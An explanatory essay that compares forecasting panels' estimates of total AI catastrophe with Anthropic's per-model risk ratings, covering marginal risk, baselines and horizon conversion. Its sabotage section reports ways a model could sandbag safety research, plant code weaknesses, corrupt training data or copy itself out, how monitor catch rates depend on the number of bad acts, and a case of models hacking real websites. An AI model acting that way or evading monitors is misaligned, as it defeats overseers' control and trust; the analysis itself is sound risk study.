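# Checking one AI model's risk figure against forecasts of total AI catastrophe

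## Two kinds of risk figure and how they differ

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe come mainly from forecasting panels and from companies that build AI models. Panels are made up of experts and practised forecasters who each submit a probability. A panel's figure is a field-wide total, meaning the probability that AI of any kind, from any developer, causes a catastrophe by a stated date. A company's assessment of one of its own models is a per-model figure, meaning an estimate of the catastrophic risk from that model alone, usually given in words rather than numbers.

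A forecast of total AI catastrophe and a risk figure for one model may both be right even when they look contradictory. Suppose a panel puts the field-wide total at 5% by 2100. That number is invented, but it falls between the median expert's two forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which were 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in a report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the risk of the model contributing to a later catastrophe by its own actions was "very low but not negligible". The two can look contradictory because few people would call a 5% chance of global catastrophe very low.

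### Who makes each figure, and for what

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists chosen for a strong record on questions that have resolved). Figures from forecasting panels mostly help people decide how much attention AI risk deserves or which AI risk to tackle first, and the panelists are not deciding whether to release a model. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, with the stated aim of helping decision-makers allocate limited resources among them.

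A developer's assessment supports a narrower decision. Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these reports give the company's reasons for going ahead with development and deployment. The board and a separate body of trustees must approve the report if such a decision rests partly on how little Anthropic's models add to the existing danger. The first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers the company's activities as a whole, so the separate report on Opus 4.6 is a better example of a per-model figure. Anthropic has also changed its ratings, raising the one for catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI acting on goals its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*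 (2026).

### Six differences

The figures differ in scope, time horizon, severity threshold, baseline, causal role, and assumptions about future safeguards and laws. Any one of these differences can make two honest estimates diverge widely.

The clearest difference is scope, since one figure covers a single model and the other covers all AI. Anthropic notes in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework behind its Risk Reports, that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers, not one. If twenty models were released over the coming decades, each with an independent 0.25% chance of causing a catastrophe, a developer could fairly call the risk from any one of them, 1 in 400, very low. But the chance that at least one of the twenty would cause a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9975^20, or about 4.9%.

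A panel's forecast may run to 2030, 2050 or 2100, and a forecast for 2100 is mostly about models that do not exist yet. Anthropic's ratings describe current models, and the company revises them within months. Other forecasters estimate annual risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI-Enabled Biorisk Memo*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models reach certain capabilities.

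The severity threshold is the number of deaths or the amount of damage that an event must reach to count as a catastrophe. It can affect a risk figure more than all other differences. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. When the event had to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the same panel's medians for 2050 were 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. A proposed US law, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan as *The Frontier Act* (2026), sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The casualty threshold is close to LEAP's lower one, but the damage threshold is a hundredth of LEAP's, so even the 62% figure can't be applied to the Act's definition. Anthropic doesn't use a numerical threshold. It uses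 "catastrophic" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence, so its "very low" rating doesn't cover accidents that kill 50 people.

Unlike a field-wide total, marginal risk is measured against a stated baseline. It is the change in the probability of catastrophe due to one model or developer, compared with the world without that model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, which are human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Say an attacker has a 1% chance of success with no AI, 4% with the best model already on the market and 4.2% with a new one. The new model adds 3.2 percentage points compared with no AI, but only 0.2 compared with the best existing model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*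 (2026) documents that developers choose different baselines.

Comparing each model with the latest rival isolates what the new release changes, but it also lets the total risk creep upwards. If every release adds 0.2 points to a baseline that already includes all the earlier releases, every developer can report a small number while the total keeps climbing. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contains this warning about "post-AI" baselines, which include the riskiest models already available. "Pre-AI" baselines are fixed at, for example, the technology of 2023. A fixed baseline guards against the creep, but it attributes to the new model dangers that would exist without it. Neither baseline is wrong, but a risk figure is close to meaningless if its baseline isn't stated.

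Risk figures also differ in the causal role AI must play for an event to count. LEAP's forecasters estimate the chance of a catastrophe that AI directly causes. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) gives the proposed US law's broader definition, which requires only that a model "materially contributes" to the harm. Anthropic's sabotage category includes even less direct causes, such as a model tampering with an organisation's work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Suppose a model corrupts some safety research in 2027, and because of the error a different model causes a disaster in 2035. A panel would count one catastrophe without needing to say which model was to blame. An assessor of the 2027 model would have to judge how much it had raised the odds of a disaster that another system caused eight years later.

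The last difference is that a probability of catastrophe by 2100 includes a guess about how companies and governments will behave until then, though this guess is seldom stated with the figure. Some LEAP forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective mandates before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's release on safety grounds by 2030. Saeri and colleagues made the assumption explicit by asking for each forecast under two scenarios. For catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities by 2030 (more than a million deaths, for example, or over $100 billion in losses), the average was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with "pragmatic" mitigations. They described those mitigations briefly and acknowledge that different experts may have pictured different policies.

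A developer's assessment depends on its current safeguards working. In February, Anthropic listed real-time filters against weapons-related requests among its protections. The Next Web reported that by August the company had disclosed that it ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, in a period that ended in April.

### Notation

Write T for the field-wide total, C for the catastrophe in question and m for a particular model. The marginal risk of m is then

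MR(m) = P(C if the developer releases m) − P(C if the developer does not release m)

where P stands for "the probability of". T always comes with a date and a severity threshold, and MR(m) has to use the same ones before anybody compares the two. The second term is the baseline. It has to describe a whole world, including whatever rivals release in the meantime. Both terms are about the effect of the decision and not about what an observer learns from it. If developers mostly release models that have passed their tests, news of a release is reassuring about the model, but the release has not thereby made anyone safer.

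MR(m) is a difference in percentage points, not a percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates why the distinction matters by noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Anthropic's report gives a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of global catastrophe as an example of the sabotage that worries Anthropic. That increase is 0.05 percentage points if the starting probability is 0.1%, and 5 points if it is 10%.

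Marginal risk can be zero even when the danger is very large. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully claim that precautions at their mine alone would have changed nothing, though some courts would still hold all five liable.

A less extreme case comes from a comment on *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong that objects to the concept of marginal risk as an excuse for reckless behaviour. The commenter imagines three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed determines whether everyone dies, and its system has only a 10% chance of being safe. The probability that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2%, and multiplying this by the 90% chance that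 the first system is unsafe gives an 89.28% chance of doom. With two developers the chance is 86.4%, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points.

The three developers are identical, so each can make the same claim about itself, and their marginal risks add up to 8.64 points out of a total of 89.28. Dividing the total by three gives nearly 30 points each, far more than any developer's marginal risk. The post's writer had at first suggested that one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total, because there are three to ten leading developers, but conceded after this exchange that the estimate was too simple. The estimate works better when the individual risks are small and independent, but they may well not be independent, since developers use similar technology and could all be wrong about it in the same way.

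MR(m) can also be negative. Anthropic argues that if it fell behind, less responsible developers might take the lead. If that is correct, some of its releases could lower the probability of catastrophe, though the company has an obvious interest in believing so. The same subtraction has given a very small negative value in a case that is far from catastrophe but can be measured. In a case study on judging bids for contracts, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reports that a human paired with an AI had a rate of inconsistent decisions 0.2% below that of two humans, across 200 synthetic cases.

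T and MR(m) are connected. For a model whose release is certain,

T = P(C if the developer does not release m) + MR(m)

and this shows how the panel and the company in the opening example can both be right. A total of 5% might be 4.99% plus 0.01 points, or 3% plus 2 points, or 5.5% minus half a point. The total does impose a ceiling, since MR(m) cannot be larger than T. A developer who reports "very low" is in no danger of hitting it.

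Anthropic also rates what it calls absolute risk, the industry-wide risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This is neither T nor MR(m), because developers' actual models and practices differ.

### Turning a long forecast into a yearly rate

Of the six differences, only the horizon has a standard conversion. The hazard rate is the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is the same every year, call it h, then the chance of getting through n years without the event is (1 − h)^n. A forecast of probability p over those n years puts the same chance at 1 − p. Setting the two equal and solving for h gives

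h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

The invented figure of 5% by 2100 covers 74 years from the end of 2026, so h = 1 − 0.95^(1/74), which is 0.069% a year, or about one chance in 1,400. Over the six months that one of Anthropic's reports might cover, it is about one in 2,900. A risk that sounded alarming for the century therefore sounds much like "very low" for half a year, even before allowing for the other five differences. Simply dividing 5% by 74 gives nearly the same annual figure, but division is less accurate for large probabilities. A 50% risk over 74 years is 0.93% a year by the formula and 0.68% by division.

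Some regulators also set limits as yearly rates. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* gives the US nuclear regulator's benchmark as a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. That limit is for one reactor, so it would be a mistake to compare it with the invented 0.069%, which is about seven times as high but covers every AI model in the world.

The weak point of the conversion is that it assumes a constant rate. Someone who expects no real danger before 2040 and a good deal afterwards can also forecast 5% by 2100, but their rate for 2027 would be near zero. LEAP's medians for rapid progress do not fit a constant rate either. Treated as a single forecast, they imply roughly 0.2% a year up to 2050 and half that afterwards. The formula gives an average over the whole period, but a developer deciding about a release this year needs the rate for the next year or two.

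Even a perfect conversion would leave the other five differences in place. A field-wide total already provides a loose ceiling on a per-model figure. It remains unclear whether the total can provide any further check and, if it can't, what the people who run forecasting panels should ask instead.

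## What panels forecast now: LEAP and AIRO

The most direct estimates now available of total catastrophe risk across the AI field come from LEAP, which collects forecasts by people, and the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute runs both and uses nearly the same definition of catastrophe for each, so their figures are easier to compare than most.

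### What LEAP asked

LEAP surveys its panel every month. The founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), says LEAP aims to track what its panelists believe about AI, because policymakers often consult experts and there was little systematic record of their views. LEAP uses the word "expert" broadly. The 277 experts in *Wave 2* (2025) included 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people working in industry. The median expert on such a panel may not have spent much time on catastrophic risk. *Wave 2* also surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

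In Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, counting only people who were alive when the five years began. At today's population, that means more than 800 million deaths. Slow disasters could also count, such as a famine that followed a cyberattack on food supplies, if enough people died within the five years and the forecaster considered AI the direct cause.

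The median expert put the probability at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). For a catastrophe of the same size from any cause, the medians were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

The share of risk that forecasters assign to AI depends partly on which catastrophes they attribute to it. The Forecasting Research Institute divided each respondent's AI forecast by their forecast for all causes. The median expert's share for AI was 67% in a world of rapid AI progress and about 30% in a world of slow progress. Some panelists argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a disaster without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. Two people could therefore expect the same wars and pandemics but submit different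 totals for AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the same 10% threshold. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. For AI experts, Hadshar reports medians of 0.35%, 5% and 12% by the same dates. When the institute scored 38 of the tournament's near-term questions in 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress.

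### Slow progress and rapid progress

LEAP's experts also answered the catastrophe question under two assumptions about the state of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median forecast for 2030 was 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one, more than twelve times as high. The rapid scenario's median was five times as high for both 2050 (5% against 1%) and 2100 (10% against 2%). Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

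The overall medians fall between the two sets, and adding a quarter of the rapid forecast to three quarters of the slow one nearly reproduces them. This weighting gives 0.31% by 2030, exactly 2% by 2050, and 4% by 2100. The 2100 figure is one percentage point too low. Medians don't have to combine this neatly, and the panelists may not have reasoned this way. But the near match illustrates that a forecast of the field-wide total also depends on how fast the forecaster expects AI to advance.

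The gap between the scenarios is four percentage points by 2050. The institute describes the scenarios as a way to partially identify the additional risk from rapid near-term progress, so the gap is not a full measure of the risk that advanced models add. The scenarios also describe progress across the whole field. A forecaster who imagines the rapid scenario pictures several developers with very capable models, many more people using them, and legislators struggling to keep up.

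If one model were removed from that world, its rivals would remain, so the world would very likely still fit the rapid scenario. The panel's 5% by 2050 is therefore an average over rapid worlds with the model and rapid worlds without it. If the two were equally likely, the forecast would be 5% whether the risks with and without the model were 5.01% and 4.99%, or 8% and 2%. The model adds 0.02 percentage points of risk in the first case and six in the second.

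### How far the threshold moves the answer

Forecasts were far higher for Wave 9's question about much smaller disasters, those causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The experts' figure is 31 times their overall median for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year.

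Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it ever happens, would happen by 2035, and a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' median probability that it happens at all gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035 and 15% or 16% by 2031.

The panel's forecasters most often expected errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate weaponization ranked lower. Many of these have no obvious way to kill 800 million people, so a low threshold adds different kinds of event as well as smaller versions of the same catastrophe. The threshold may also affect which group sounds more worried, since superforecasters gave higher probabilities than experts on the 50-death question in 2026 but far lower ones on the 10% question in 2022.

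Measured by deaths, the top severity level in the study by Saeri and colleagues falls between LEAP's two thresholds. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise. Over three rounds in late 2025, experts rated the risks within their own expertise by spreading probability across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The top level included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilization-scale harm to things like privacy and democratic norms. The full rubric from MIT FutureTech also includes authoritarian lock-in. An accident that killed 50 people would be two levels below the top, under "substantial", which covers 1 to 99 casualties.

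With that definition, the probabilities for 2030 are far higher than LEAP's. Assuming organizations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, experts on average gave a 21.0% chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% from the centralization of power, and 12.8% from false or misleading information. The highest figure, 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, is about 70 times LEAP's 0.3%. Eighteen of the 24 risks reached at least 10%.

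Part of the explanation is how each study equates deaths with dollars. LEAP's lower threshold is met by either 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which works out to $2 billion per death. The Delphi study's is met by either a million deaths or $100 billion, which works out to $100,000 per death. Nobody at either institution proposed these ratios as values for a life, but they suggest that LEAP's threshold is usually easier to reach through deaths and the Delphi study's through financial loss. An expert in the Delphi study could therefore give a high chance of "catastrophe" while expecting a severe financial loss and few deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that the harms listed at one level may not be equally bad.

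LEAP's figures are medians and the Delphi study's are means, which also affects how they compare. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. A few very worried experts can therefore raise the mean a lot without changing the median, though it is hard to say how much this contributed to the difference without seeing the individual answers.

The study also has no field-wide total. The 24 risks shouldn't be added up, because they overlap. For example, if competition led a developer to release an unsafe model and terrorists used it to build a bioweapon, the disaster could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9^18). If the risks overlapped completely, the chance would be no higher than that of the largest, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues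 did not ask for the joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one, since the outcomes are probably correlated.

They also compared their results with earlier tournaments, where the forecasts for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, and attributed the difference to their more lenient definition. That seems right, but the change in threshold from 800 million deaths to one million coincided with new kinds of harm and a different average, so nobody can say how much the lower threshold contributed on its own.

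### A panel of four AI models

AIRO went online in September 2026. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no more than one from each family. The index, produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many AI benchmarks. At launch the four models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The dashboard then takes the unweighted median of the four answers.

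The main question is about an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the proximate cause. On September 10, 2026, the models' median probability for such an event was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The table compares these with the human forecasts for the same threshold.

| Forecast (median) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
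|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, overall, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress, 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress, 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, four AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

For 2050 and 2100, the AI models are more pessimistic than LEAP's experts were, even when those experts assumed rapid progress. The models' forecasts are close to those of the tournament's AI experts, but this similarity is weaker evidence than it looks because the models search the web before they answer, and the human forecasts are published there.

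The median of four answers is the average of the middle two. For 2050, the median was 6%, and the answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since neither of the middle two can exceed 7.5%, both must be at least 4.5%. So three of the models were fairly close together, and Opus 5 was far below them. The median doesn't reflect that gap, since it would have been 6% even if Opus 5 had answered 0.1%. Four models from two companies are also a narrow panel. Their training probably has a good deal in common, so they may share mistakes.

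The 12-month figure is the closest in time to a decision about releasing a model, and it is very small. Almost all of the risk that AIRO's models forecast through 2030 comes after the first year, much of it presumably from systems that nobody has built yet.

AIRO also covers smaller harms, including human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents. The Forecasting Research Institute counts these events if they cause either enough deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage, for instance 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. That equates to $2.2 million per death, which is far from the figures in both LEAP and the Delphi study.

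### Forecasts that depend on capabilities or policy

A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that some other event occurs. AIRO's conditional forecasts assume a particular value for the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead. Each AI model first forecasts that score. On September 10, the median forecast for March 10, 2027, was 176. Each model then forecasts the probability of catastrophe again, assuming that the score lands at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, a level it gives the score a one-in-four chance of exceeding. On this assumption, the forecast probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 across the four models. Applying that factor to the overall forecast of 0.47% gives about 0.67%.

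The best score on the index belongs to a particular model, so this forecast is closer to a per-model figure than LEAP's scenarios are. But the condition doesn't specify whose model it will be, and the catastrophe may come from any AI system by 2030. A high score in March would also suggest that the whole field is moving quickly, so the factor of 1.42 may not measure the effect of any release.

The AIRO white paper adds preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios. These could be more useful to a government, which can choose a policy but not next March's top score. The institute hopes conditional forecasts will help researchers study how capabilities and policy interventions affect catastrophic risk. But a policy that applies to every developer would change many models at once, so a forecast of its effect would be no easier to attribute to any one model.

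There is some reason to doubt the answers themselves. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters at this task.

### Why anyone would trust an AI forecaster

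The record is much better on ordinary questions. The institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and software generates the rest from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. Epoch AI notes that the outcomes are unknown when the models answer, so no model can have seen them in training.

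In July 2026 several AI systems reached parity with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgment about one-off events, not just a search for past rates.

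Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison are out of date. Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those answers, a method it concedes becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. A contest in which people still compete answers most of it. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

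This record applies only partly to AIRO, because AIRO gives general-purpose models a search tool, while Cassi's specialized system breaks a question into smaller ones, retrieves up-to-date information and combines several models' answers. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialized systems. If so, the gap should soon close.

The larger difficulty is that the question about a catastrophe by 2030 will resolve only once, while ForecastBench questions resolve quickly and in large numbers. A new system typically appears on the preliminary leaderboard after about ten days, once at least 225 of its questions have resolved, and it can join the main leaderboard after 50 days. That much feedback makes it possible to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

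Even then, the answer will provide very little information unless it is yes. AIRO's models put the probability of catastrophe at 0.47%, while superforecasters put it at 0.01% in 2022. If 2030 ends without a catastrophe, AIRO's models will have given that outcome a probability of 99.53% and the superforecasters 99.99%. The result would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.005 to 1, although the two estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 47. Someone could be excellent at forecasting elections and share prices and still be wrong about catastrophe by that much without any score revealing it.

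The forecasts that can be checked in the meantime are mostly about AI progress, and forecasters have done badly on them. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd, a LEAP panelist, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI had reached 94% by September. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Todd reports that OpenAI announced in September that AI had solved one.

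This is a reason to think LEAP's overall medians are too low. A panel that underestimates progress has probably put too little weight on the rapid scenario, and its experts' forecast for 2100 rises from 5% to 10% in that scenario. The inference isn't certain, because predicting what AI can do is different from predicting the damage it will cause. Todd notes that most forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right about that.

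## What a developer reports: Anthropic's Risk Reports

LEAP and AIRO give numerical estimates of the danger from all AI. Anthropic mostly rates the danger from its own AI in words, and whether a panel's number is relevant to those ratings depends on what Anthropic means by them. Its Risk Reports are a good place to find out because they are unusually detailed. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that no other leading AI company explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way.

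### What the ratings cover

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic assessed four routes to catastrophe. The first is sabotage by a model working inside an organisation. The second is automated research and development (R&D), where AI speeds up technology so much that the balance of power shifts or people lose control. The third is known chemical or biological weapons held by individuals or small groups, and the fourth is novel ones, made by better-funded teams, that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Most of the analysis is about Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, so the ratings are much like per-model figures even though the report covers the whole company.

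The August report is 186 pages long. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through it section by section, and the August column below follows that account.

| Route to catastrophe | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage (in August, "misalignment in high-stakes settings") | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated R&D | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Known weapons: very low but not negligible. Novel weapons: low, with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible |

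As thezvi points out, "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so the choice between them is partly a matter of impression.

In all four categories, Anthropic's February rating is the same for the absolute risk and for its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that from other developers' systems. It would be odd for numerical estimates of the two to match. If five identical developers each added an independent 0.01%, the marginal risk of each would be about 0.01% and the absolute risk about 0.05%. "Very low" presumably covers both, which means the scale is too coarse to show a fivefold difference.

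### Sabotage and the total inside it

Anthropic described eight sabotage pathways. Opus 4.6 could, for instance, deliberately do poor work on safety research, hide weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, corrupt its successors' training data, or copy itself to an outside server.

For each pathway, Anthropic asked how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult its hardest action would be. Frequency matters because every bad action is a chance to get caught. If monitors independently caught 5% of bad actions, a plan that needed 100 of them would escape notice 0.6% of the time, while a single well-chosen act would escape 95% of the time. For the rare acts, Anthropic relied on evidence that Opus 4.6 wasn't skilled enough to pick the right moment and hide what it had done. Deliberately poor research needs many bad actions, but each looks like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic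 rated monitoring a weak safeguard against it and relied more on tests in which the model showed little sign of a tendency to do this.

Anthropic's example of severe sabotage is a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. Anthropic reasons that this would do about half as much expected harm as the catastrophes themselves. To get the added risk in percentage points, a reader would have to multiply the chance of sabotage by 0.5 and by the chance of a global catastrophe without the sabotage.

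That last number is close to what a panel forecasts, so a per-model figure of this kind is calculated partly from a total for the whole field. If a panel doubled its forecast, the sabotage figure would double as well, even if nobody had learned anything new about the model. A panel whose forecast is used to calculate such a figure can't also serve as an independent check on it.

### Why the rating rose

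By August Anthropic had a more formal method. It defined misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. A computation is misaligned, roughly, if it could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Anthropic then separated three kinds of misalignment: the kind it already knows about, an unknown and severe kind that is pervasive (appearing across a broad range of situations), and an unknown and severe kind that depends on context and so might not show up in testing. The risk from each kind is

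risk = P × H × U

where P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the fraction of that harm that goes unmitigated. The three results add up to the risk from misalignment that arises by itself on the eight pathways. Anthropic argues separately that other pathways, and misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose, add little.

Anthropic fills this in with words instead of numbers, so there is no per-model figure for a forecaster to dispute. For known misalignment, P is high by definition, so the case depends on low expected harm and on safeguards that would probably work. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic says only that mitigation is "somewhat likely", so the case depends almost entirely on P, which it considers very low. thezvi disputes that mitigation is even somewhat likely, because people are unlikely to have mitigated pervasive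 misalignment that nobody has detected. For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic considers the expected harm low but is less sure.

The factors also depend on one another. Much of the argument assumes that the models lack strong covert abilities, meaning that they can't reason or act without leaving evidence, and Anthropic accepts that several of its other claims would fail if this one did. To take invented numbers, if the assumption has a 95% chance of being right, and the risk is 0.01% if it is right and 2% if it is wrong, then the overall risk is about 0.11%. That is eleven times what it would be if the assumption were certain. A company can therefore believe its own argument and still need to give a higher rating than the argument supports.

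Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", a change that Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributed to recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web reported that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating but raised it because of uncertainty. The decision was contested inside the company, according to a review of the draft that Anthropic commissioned from one of its own models and published.

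Anthropic rated one part of the overall risk, deliberately engineered misalignment, as low, so the total can't be "very low", as thezvi points out. He would be inclined to call it "medium". One reason is an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records, which casts doubt on its confidence that it would catch a misbehaving model.

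After discovering that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors, Anthropic also raised its assessment of the chemical and biological risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The revision reflected new information about the same models in the same month. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed.

### New models rated against old ones

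Between Risk Reports, Anthropic often rates a new model by comparing it with earlier ones. In a report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Later, but before the August report, Anthropic published a system card (a document of pre-release test results) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are two forms of one model. It wrote there that its assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is low". It's unclear whether this was an increase from "very low", because in February Anthropic had summed up its four ratings as "low" even though three of them were "very low".

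Some of the evidence in Anthropic's February report comes from an older model. In one trial, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. That is 2.53 times as high, just under Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every participant's plan had critical failures. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6 because any model at least as capable as Opus 4 gets the stronger safeguards anyway. It saves the expensive trials for weaker models that might not need the stronger safeguards. This makes sense for choosing safeguards, but it means nobody has measured how much Opus 4.6 would help people draft such a plan.

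The comparisons are also getting harder to make. Axios reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an internal model it doesn't plan to release, because the company's most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in models' abilities.

### METR's review

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reviewed the section on automated R&D in the February report (METR 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to show this.

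Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic and was therefore a long way from automating R&D. Tests could no longer settle the matter. The model scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had chosen for ruling out the ability to replace such a researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could become a replacement within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

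The lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. People who put the chance at 45% and at 0.1% would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result would not show that the risk was very low. Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. According to the updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly gave the lower answer. METR also thought the survey's title and wording might have nudged people to play down the model's abilities.

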